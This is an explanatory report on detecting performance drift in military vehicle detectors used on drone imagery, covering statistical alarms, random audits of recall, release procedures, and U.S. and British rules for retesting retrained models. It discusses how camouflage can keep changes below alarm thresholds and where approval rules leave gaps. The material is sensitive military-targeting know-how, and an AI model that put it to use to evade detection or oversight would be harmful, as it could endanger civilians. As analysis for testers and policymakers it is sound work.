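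The standard test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, examines one number in the embedding at a time. It compares the shares of old and new images that fall below each possible value and reports the largest gap. If 30% of the summer reference frames and 75% of the new frames have a value below 0.4, the gap there is 0.45. With 1,000 reference frames and 64 new ones, chance produces a gap above about 0.18 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.45 sets off the alarm.

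An embedding may contain 512 numbers, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 26 false alarms per batch. A Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive. Other tests compare whole embeddings. One trains a small model to tell old images from new ones and finds no drift if the model does no better than guessing.

Feature comparison is good at catching a change that affects the whole picture. DataEval gives the example of heavy fog for a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images. But a change of lighting can set off the same alarm even if the detector works as well as before. Large batches make such needless alarms more likely. With 10,000 frames in each set, a gap of only 0.02 is enough to set one off. One of DataEval's tests therefore treats every batch as having at most 75 images, so that only a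 shift of about 0.2 standard deviations or more triggers an alarm.

A new vehicle variant may not set off the alarm, because it changes only a few pixels in each frame. A handful of strange images can also go unnoticed in a large batch of ordinary ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring decisions about risks such as fraud, describes a similar weakness, in which fraudsters change their methods but keep their transactions looking ordinary, so this kind of alarm has nothing to detect. Camouflage has the same purpose, since a good net makes a frame with a vehicle look like one without.

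### Tests on aerial images and daily monitoring

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three free monitoring tools. They trained three models to name the type of scene in an aerial photograph, then ran them on photographs from other collections. On one collection, accuracy fell from about 98% to between 84% and 91%, depending on the model. The tools compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 new images with the reference set.

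Larger windows of images generally made the shift easier to detect, but results also depended on the test. A test that adds up the differences between old and new images, instead of using only the largest, did well even with 16 images, while another detected little until the windows grew. The same test could perform differently with another model or image collection, so a developer can't pick the best one from a published ranking.

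The experiment counted only alarms on shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The results therefore don't show which test has a false-alarm rate that a busy team could tolerate. The task was also easier than monitoring a military detector, because the whole scene came from a new source, whereas a new camouflage net on a truck changes far less of the scene.

Almansour and Tonguz also tried checking each image separately. Most of these checks took less than a millisecond, but at a setting that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. Checking a window of images together works better, but a window of 64 takes about an hour to fill at one frame a minute, a rate that avoids near-duplicates.

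False alarms accumulate when software runs a drift test every day. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) used income records to simulate 30 days of monitoring without drift. A popular index that sorts values into bins gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size.

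Singh then shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days, while a test that compared all 14 features together detected almost nothing at its default settings. A combined test could similarly miss a change in drone imagery, which may also affect only a small part of the data. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables give the same counts with and without it, so this experiment is poor evidence for the correction.

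The Navy's mine-hunting project compared features of sonar images. According to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, a vendor's account of its own product, developers received alerts about inconsistent image data and could view a map of the embeddings to look for the cause. Fiddler does not report how many declines the alerts caught or how many alerts were false.

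### Tracking confidence and detection counts

Another alarm monitors the detector's output. Software records the confidence of every box, calculates its entropy, and compares this week's values with those from a reference period, often with the KS test. It can also track the number of boxes per frame and the share in each class. The software should include boxes below the display threshold, as in choosing frames for annotation.

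This alarm goes off when sleet blurs vehicles and lowers their scores from 0.9 to 0.6. It doesn't go off for some harmless changes that would trigger a feature alarm. According to DataEval, a lighting change that doesn't make the model less certain raises no alert. But if a drone starts flying higher, every vehicle may score slightly lower while its box remains correct and visible, which will set off a false alarm.

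Like uncertainty sampling, this alarm misses confident errors and vehicles that the detector fails to box. If the detector labels a new decoy as a tank with a score of 0.97, average confidence may even rise.

Counts are hard to interpret because the number of real vehicles also changes. A detector with 80% recall finds 40 of 50 vehicles a day. If snow lowers its recall to 60%, it finds 30, but it would also find about 30 if recall held and a quarter of the vehicles left. If recall falls to 60% while reinforcements raise the number of vehicles to 67, it still finds about 40, so the count doesn't change. An analyst who knows from other intelligence that a brigade has arrived can notice that the count should have risen.

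*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two ways to estimate a radar detector's error rate from its output. The better one uses the mix of classes in the training labels as its reference, rather than the mix in the detector's own output. Most of its estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error rate, but an error of that size could hide a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. The training mix may also be a poor reference after a brigade moves.

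### Measuring disagreement between models

Developers can set up a disagreement alarm by running a second detector on the same frames. Software pairs boxes that overlap and have the same class, then calculates the share of all boxes left unpaired. If that share is normally 15% and rises to 35% after the first snow, at least one detector has probably gotten worse. The alarm works best if the detectors were trained on different data. For example, a detector trained on desert images and one trained on snow should disagree in winter.

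Disagreement can also rise because the second detector has failed while the one in service still works, or because the second detector's developer has split "truck" into two classes. The alarm misses any vehicle that neither detector marks, because a shared miss produces no disagreement.

Some methods get similar information from one detector. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) runs the detector on altered copies of the same image and measures how well its boxes overlap from copy to copy. In controlled tests on two public image collections, the score agreed more than 90% of the time with standard measures that require labels. One collection was KITTI, and a later relabeling project found that its original labels lack about 41.5% of the objects. If the standard measures used those labels, agreement with them is little evidence of how the detector performs on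 the unlabeled objects.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use boxes that the detector normally discards. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and then keeps the best one. If a final box has high confidence and the discarded boxes around it do too, detection has probably worked. If the final box has low confidence but the discarded boxes still cluster around the same spot, the detector has probably mistaken something for an object. The method combines these signs into two scores, *C* for consistent low-confidence boxes and *R* for reliable high-confidence ones, and estimates:

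mAP = *w*₀ + *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*R*

Software finds the three weights from labeled images that it has degraded by varying amounts, for example with noise or fog. Yoo and colleagues report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave. They also argue that comparing image features is not enough for object detection, because a detector's performance depends on factors such as object size and how much of each object is hidden.

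The method should work better for fog than for camouflage, because fog resembles the damage used to set the weights. A weak box on a vehicle under camouflage netting would lower the estimated mAP, which is at least the right direction, but a vehicle with no box would add nothing to either score.

### The Army's Drift Avoidance Value

The Army Research Laboratory wants to know when drift affects its object detectors. Garcia-Rubio and Heck developed an alarm for this purpose with colleagues, including two from the laboratory, and describe it in *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*. The alarm calculates a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each kind of target, such as tanks and humans, and alerts users when the detector may need retraining.

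The value combines images, the detector's confidence scores, and human corrections. The conference abstract doesn't give the formula or the alert threshold. Including corrections is sensible because a person can reject a box that the detector scored at 0.97, a mistake that an alarm based on confidence alone would miss. Having a separate value for each class also makes it less likely that an average across classes will hide a failure on tanks.

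The researchers trained a detector from the widely used YOLO family on thousands of images and tested it on 200. Users corrected its output, and retraining on 200 additional images with these corrections raised accuracy by 3%. Garcia-Rubio and Heck call this a significant gain for so few images, but 3% of 200 images is six images, which could easily be chance. The abstract also doesn't make clear whether the researchers measured the gain on images not used in training.

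The study reports that the values can detect drift, but not how large a decline must be to trigger the alarm or how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. It shows that an alarm can use operators' corrections, but it doesn't solve the problem of unseen misses, because a user who overlooks a tank supplies no correction.

### What soldiers noticed in the Scarlet Dragon exercises

Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was getting worse in changing weather, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Probasco reports that the algorithm still worked at the time, so the soldiers had noticed a partial decline. Operators also disabled algorithms when they saw accuracy falling. Probasco suggests that this skepticism was justified, unlike the soldiers' early doubts that AI would be useful for artillery.

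The episode shows that people can be good monitors. The soldiers knew how the algorithm had performed before and could connect its decline with the weather. Feature comparison can detect that the images have changed, but it can't determine whether the change matters to a mission. The company engineers worked beside the soldiers, which also made it easy for the soldiers to report what they noticed.

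Probasco gives no figures for the decline and doesn't say how long it lasted before anyone noticed. She also doesn't say whether the soldiers saw wrong boxes or missing ones. The exercises used practice targets, so someone knew where the targets were and could have pointed out a miss. In a war, nobody has a complete list of the enemy's vehicles to check against. Soldiers can describe only the declines they noticed, so we can't tell from their accounts how many they missed.

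Switching a detector off protects the mission from bad output, but it also ends the supply of corrections, as it did in Somalia. Developers can reduce this loss by running the detector in the background with its boxes hidden, so they can later check whether it recovered when the weather cleared. Operators are also more likely to switch off a detector that covers the screen with false alarms than one that misses vehicles, which is less annoying and may stay in use longer.

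### Why frames chosen for labeling can't measure performance

Recall can be badly wrong if developers calculate it from the labeled field frames they already have, which are those that operators corrected or active learning selected.

Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles, each alone in its frame. The detector scores 700 of them well above the display threshold and 100 close to it, and half of those 100 appear on the screen. It gives the other 200 no box, so its recall is 75%. In snow, it scores only 500 well above the threshold and 100 close to it, and gives 400 no box, so its recall falls to 55%. If the software selects only the frames with scores close to the threshold, it picks 100 vehicles in either condition, and the detector shows 50 of them, so measured recall is 50% with or without snow.

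Operators' corrections are also biased because the number of missed vehicles they add depends on how hard they look. If they add 40 in a week, the detector missed at least 40. If the number rises to 60, the detector may have gotten worse, but there may also have been more vehicles, or operators may have had more time to search.

### Measuring recall with a random audit

A random audit avoids these biases because neither the detector nor the operator affects which frames people search. Testers randomly draw a recording and then one frame from it, as they would for a random labeling quota, except that they give longer recordings a proportionally higher chance. Annotators search each frame without seeing the detector's boxes. Software then compares the vehicles they found with the boxes operators would have seen at the display threshold, and testers calculate recall from the matches.

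To detect a decline, testers compare two periods. The number of vehicles they need in each is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new recall. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a fall from 80% to 70%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

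The table assumes one vehicle per 100 frames and ten seconds to search a frame.

| Fall in recall | Vehicles per period | Frames per period | Hours of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 109,000 | 303 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 29,000 | 81 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 7,900 | 22 |
| 80% to 50% | 36 | 3,600 | 10 |

A small audit can catch a collapse, but catching a slow decline takes a lot of work. With 100 vehicles in each period, testers would miss a fall in recall from 80% to 70% about 62% of the time. Detecting a fall in precision also takes about 290 examples, but these are boxes the detector has already drawn, so checking them at five seconds each takes 24 minutes, compared with 81 hours for recall.

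The 290 vehicles must be independent. One truck in 600 consecutive frames counts as one vehicle, because if the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Vehicles from the same flight also share weather and camera angle. If testers take five vehicles from each flight and the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.2, they need 1.8 times as many vehicles, or about 520.

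A large program can still manage an audit of this size. Over a 90-day cycle, 29,000 frames come to about 320 a day, which take less than an hour to search. Each period's result can also serve as the baseline for the next. But the audit produces a reliable figure only for all vehicles combined. If launchers make up 5% of the vehicles, a sample of 290 vehicles contains about 15 launchers, too few to reveal anything but a very large decline in how well the detector finds them.

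### Cheaper audits and their biases

*Stratified sampling* divides the frames into groups and searches some groups more heavily. Suppose 100,000 frames contain 1,000 vehicles, and half of the vehicles are in the 10,000 frames that show roads or tree lines. Testers search 4,000 of those 10,000 frames and find 200 vehicles, of which the detector marked 170 (85%). They search 7,200 of the other 90,000 frames and find 40 vehicles, of which the detector marked 22 (55%).

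Adding these results together gives 192 out of 240, or 80%, which is too high because the sample contains too few vehicles from open country. Each group holds half of the vehicles, so the correct estimate is halfway between 85% and 55%, or 70%. Its margin of error is about eight points either way, roughly the same as for 11,200 frames drawn at random. In this case, stratification mainly gives a more precise figure for roads and tree lines. It saves more work when nearly all vehicles are in a few kinds of place, but testers who skip the other places can't measure recall in them.

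*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a way to choose which examples to label specifically for measuring performance. Software matches each new batch of unlabeled data to the previous one and carries the original labels forward from batch to batch. People then label the examples that add the most uncertainty to the performance estimate. The method assumes gradual change, so the first heavy snowfall could make the matches unreliable. For a detector, the method would also need to match whole frames or image tiles, because the detector draws no box around a vehicle it misses.

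*A second sensor*, such as radar or a thermal camera, can provide a list of vehicles to check the detector against. If the radar finds 200 vehicles and the detector marks 150 of them, the detector's recall appears to be 75%. This is accurate only if the vehicles the radar finds are as easy for the detector as those the radar misses. A vehicle under a thick net in a forest may be hard for both to find, and leaving such vehicles out of the count makes the estimate too high.

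*Ground confirmation* is the best evidence that a particular vehicle was there, but the vehicles troops find are a poor sample. Troops reach only some places, often weeks later, and by then vehicles that could still drive have usually left. The remaining wrecks include many vehicles that the detector helped to find and destroy, so this estimate also tends to be too high.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare these biases. The detector finds 90% of the 700 vehicles in the open and 20% of the 300 under nets. Annotators in a random audit see 95% and 50% of these groups, respectively, and the second sensor picks up 80% and 10%. Troops can inspect the wrecks of half the vehicles that the detector found and a tenth of those it missed.

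| Method | Vehicles counted | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge | 1,000 | 69% |
| Random audit | 815 | 77% |
| Second sensor | 590 | 86% |
| Ground confirmation | 376 | 92% |

Even the random audit overestimates recall by eight points, because annotators also overlook netted vehicles. Testers can use the other methods to check how much the annotators miss. When troops find a vehicle under a net, testers can mix frames from earlier video of the place with ordinary frames and give them to annotators who don't know about the discovery. If the annotators find only half of such vehicles, the audit is undercounting netted vehicles, and testers can report a lower recall.

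## Who tests and approves a detector that keeps changing?

Developers can retrain a detector overnight, but testers may need weeks to find out whether the new version is better. Maven's staff once produced versions about 20 hours apart, while annotators may need 81 hours for a random audit that can reveal a ten-point fall in recall. Until the evidence arrives, a commander must choose between a detector that is known to be failing and a replacement that may be worse. Retraining can change any box the detector draws, even if the camera, the display and most of the software stay the same, and a version with better average recall can still miss vehicles that the old one found.

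The better choice depends largely on how soon someone would notice a bad version. Suppose snow lasts 12 weeks and makes the current detector miss 40 more vehicles a week. A retrained version has an 80% chance of preventing those misses and a 20% chance of adding 100 more a week. A two-week test catches every bad version.

| Choice | If the version is good | If the version is bad | Average result |
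|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, notice a bad version after six weeks | 480 misses prevented | 600 misses added | 264 prevented |
| Release now, notice a bad version after one week | 480 prevented | 100 added | 364 prevented |
| Test for two weeks, then release | 400 prevented | Not released | 320 prevented |
| Review for 90 days, then release | None prevented, the snow has gone | Not released | None prevented |

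With these invented numbers, testing first is better if a bad version would otherwise stay in use for more than about three weeks. It quite likely would, because operators seldom see the targets a detector misses. The calculation leaves out false alarms, and finding more tanks doesn't make up for a strike on a civilian truck that the detector misidentified as a launcher.

### Directive 3000.09 on changes to a weapon

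The main U.S. policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change to it must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order more tests of each new state. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for further testing.

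These rules fit a retrained detector awkwardly. Retraining usually doesn't change a system's operating states, such as searching or tracking, so a version that has stopped recognizing launchers could pass a check for new states. The directive also doesn't define "critical safety features." Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so testers might focus on false alarms and wrong classes and pay less attention to misses. A broader requirement, that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, covers misses too, but it sets no minimum recall or number of test images.

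The directive also supports fast updates. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data, because a weapon that nobody can correct quickly is also dangerous.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt. A modified weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no threshold for how much retraining would require a new approval. But each update is compared with the version that officials approved, not with the update before it, so small changes can add up. If each of 20 updates changed the result for a random 2% of vehicles, about 28% of results would differ from those of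 the approved version.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules.

### Detectors that only advise people

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it appears not to cover a detector that marks vehicles for an analyst watching video from an unarmed drone. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets and cue them to an operator. The directive would cover the same model if engineers installed it in an armed drone's targeting system.

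Maven Smart System is close to this boundary, since it helps users choose and strike targets but doesn't fire weapons itself. Public accounts don't show how the Pentagon classifies it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That change would probably bring more detectors under the retesting rule. It could also delay updates for analysts who use the same detector for work unrelated to strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a more limited update of the definitions.

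Advisory detectors still come under the Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020. These require AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life, but they don't specify how often or how thoroughly to test. CDAO's 2024 guidance describes two kinds of test. The model test can be quick and automated, but the mission test needs operators, realistic opponents and time.

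### Pressure for faster approval in 2026

The rules for weapons are being revised. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. On June 5 a presidential order, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A revised text does not appear to be public.

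The order also gave the Pentagon and intelligence leaders 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The White House is to review these methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may not see all of them.

Some senators want firmer limits. Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised directive compressed testing or sped up fielding. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set legal requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House version of the defense bill leaves more to the Pentagon and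 that it is uncertain whether the new rules will pass Congress.

In a memo on counter-drone systems signed on September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required approving officials to treat delay as a risk and to use tests that other services have already done, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If testing suggests low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. Legal reviews of weapons should take ten days once reviewers have the necessary information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, but the published summaries mention no such duty for an official who approves one, which makes approval the easier choice.

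The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon announcement *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The announcement doesn't explain whether retraining counts as a material change. If it doesn't, a retrained detector could skip a new safety review even though it now makes different mistakes. Reusing tests also has limits, because a good result in the desert is weak evidence of recall in snow. The memo applies only to counter-drone systems, and Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth had reissued it, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

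### Article 36 and Britain's JSP 936

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

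Article 36 doesn't specify when a software update makes a weapon new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. An update that improves recognition of a familiar tank seems to raise no new legal question. An update that adds a class for people, or adapts a weapon used in open desert for use in towns, probably would, because lawyers would need to know how often the detector confuses civilians with fighters. It is harder to decide whether a purely advisory detector is a means or method of warfare.

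JSP 936, the British defense ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defense, including systems that are not weapons, and makes senior officers accountable for its responsible use. An advisory detector that falls outside the main American directive on autonomous weapons would therefore still come under Britain's main policy on military AI.

### NGA's accreditation of models

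NGA, the U.S. imagery agency, launched a pilot program for accrediting computer-vision models in 2024. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes the pilot's aim as a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable such models are. Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, told reporters he hoped the pilot would become a "pathfinder" for the Pentagon and the wider intelligence community, Breaking Defense reported. The agency later put its chief AI officer in charge of the pilot.

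NGA (2024) explained in its announcement that accreditation examines the methodology and robustness of a program's development and test procedures. A developer would therefore have to show how it builds and tests models, as well as how one model scores. By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to join a 90-day process for validating algorithms, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in winning contracts, because buyers would regard those models as vetted for operational use.

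No public source explains whether a company may retrain an accredited model without a new review. Later versions might keep their accreditation if NGA accredits the procedure used to make them, but any retraining might end the accreditation if it applies to one particular model. At 90 days per review, a company that submitted one version at a time could get only about four accredited in a year. It might then choose not to retrain a model whose performance is declining, to avoid losing the accreditation.

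NGA could avoid this by approving a plan for future changes that limits what developers may alter and sets tests every version must pass. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans from makers of AI medical devices. NGA's plan might cover new images of existing classes but require a new review for an added class or another type of sensor.

### Continuous testing of Maven

The main public account of continuous testing in Maven is still Probasco's, in which MORSE Corporation tested what other companies developed. Separating these jobs makes sense because a developer under pressure to deliver has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably.

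Public accounts do not include the test images, pass marks or results, and they do not show whether MORSE could stop a release or only report a problem. If NGA still produces the models after the 2026 transfer of Maven Smart System to CDAO, one agency may test a detector before delivery while another tests the software that displays its boxes, and neither may test how well analysts perform with both.

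Continuous testing can also make a held-out test set less useful. Suppose developers submit 20 versions, all with a true recall of 80%, and the tester runs each on the same 400 vehicles. If the versions' chance errors were unrelated, the best would score about 84% by luck. Developers who picked that version would report a four-point gain that doesn't exist. Real versions share most of their training data and make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Testers can limit it by giving developers less detailed results and keeping a second set of images for the final decision.

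### How to release a new version

Suppose version 12 of the detector is in service and developers have just trained version 13. A careful release would go as follows.

1. **Freeze the data and the model.** Developers stop changing version 13 and save the model, its training frames and labels, the class list and the display threshold. They also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone changes even one label. New corrections go into version 14.
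2. **Test on fixed and fresh images.** The fixed set shows whether version 13 has lost an ability that version 12 had. The fresh set contains recent frames that annotators have searched without seeing either detector's boxes. Running both versions on the same vehicles also saves labeling. If recall rises from 80% to 85% and the versions disagree on 15% of vehicles, testers need about 470 vehicles to detect the difference reliably. With a separate set for each version, they would need about 900 per set.
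3. **Compare by class and region.** Testers count gains and losses separately for launchers and trucks, and for woods and open ground, using limits they set before seeing the results. Mistakes about civilians need their own limit. Whitworth called telling combatants from noncombatants one of the hardest tasks in targeting. Even a perfect result can leave some doubt. If version 13 calls none of 300 civilian trucks a launcher, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.
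4. **Run it beside the old version.** Both versions process the same live video, but operators see only version 12's boxes. Annotators check the places where the versions differ and search some whole frames for vehicles that both missed. A small drone may lack the computing power for two models, in which case developers can run version 13 on its recordings after it lands.
5. **Release to a few units.** Officials choose units on different kinds of terrain and tell operators what has changed and where they now need to search more carefully. They also decide in advance what would end the trial, such as a set number of missed launchers in open ground. Annotators keep searching random frames from these units throughout the trial.
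6. **Keep a way back.** Technical staff keep version 12 on each system, with its own threshold and class list, so they can restore it without waiting for a download. Data managers also set aside labels that began as version 13's suggestions. Otherwise its mistakes could enter version 14 even after every unit had gone back to version 12.

An armed force should also keep its own copies of old versions of the detector. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with limited exceptions. A force that relied on such a company's servers could lose the ability to return to an earlier version when the contract ended.

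U.S. documents require only parts of this procedure.

| Step | What official documents require or allow | What engineers add |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | AI principles require auditable data sources and documentation | A fixed version, closed training set and file fingerprints |
| Test | Directive 3000.09 requires testing of changes to covered weapons | Separate fixed and fresh test sets |
| Compare | The directive requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's targets or surroundings change enough | Limits on losses for each class and region |
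| Run beside the old version | No specific requirement in the directive | The whole step |
| Release to a few units | The counter-drone memo provides for conditional and time-limited approvals | A trial on varied terrain with rules for stopping |
| Keep a way back | The directive requires that operators can deactivate functions | A working copy of the previous version |

Deactivating a detector and restoring the previous version are different safeguards. The first stops bad output but leaves operators to search the video unaided.

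### When one unit's correction changes another unit's detector

Suppose an operator in the north sees a truck under a tarpaulin and knows from a radio intercept that it carries a launcher. The operator correctly changes the label from "truck" to "launcher". Annotators then label similar frames, and developers use them to train version 13. In the south, where farmers cover their trucks with the same tarpaulins, the new version marks a farm truck as a launcher. An operator there accepts the detection, and a commander orders a strike.

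Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorize, direct or operate a covered weapon to do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The southern operator and commander therefore remain responsible for their part in the strike. The service that owns the weapon is responsible for testing changes, and the AI principles make Pentagon personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. None of these rules assigns responsibility for how a correction made in one unit affects another.

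The northern operator has the weakest connection to the mistake, because the label was right for that truck and the operator did not decide where the next version would go. Punishing operators for such effects would also discourage them from making corrections. The official who approved version 13 for the south is a better candidate for blame, because that person could see the test results and restrict the version to the north.

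That official may still have had no warning. If the southern test images included no farm trucks under tarpaulins, every score could have looked good. Investigators would need to ask whether the testers should have known to include them, and whether anyone told the southern operators that the definition of "launcher" had effectively widened. NSPM-11 doesn't clearly settle the matter either. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders are personally accountable for its rules on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance, which is narrower than accountability for every detector error.

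To reconstruct the case, an investigator would need:

- the video, the boxes and scores, the display threshold and the version in use at the time
- the southern operator's actions and how long the operator had to review the box
- the exact training set, with each label's history from the first suggestion to final approval
- test results for the same class and region, including any failures that officials accepted
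- the name of the approving official, the limits on use and what operators were told about the update.

A September 2026 Pentagon instruction requires some similar records from software teams that use AI. They must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction concerns AI-assisted programming, so it may not apply to a detector's training labels.

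With complete records, investigators could run version 12 on the southern video. If it also classified the farm truck as a launcher, the northern correction probably didn't cause the mistake. If it didn't, they could retrain version 13 without the disputed labels. Because detectors trained on identical data can differ by chance, investigators would have to train several with the labels and several without, then compare how often each group mistakes the truck for a launcher.
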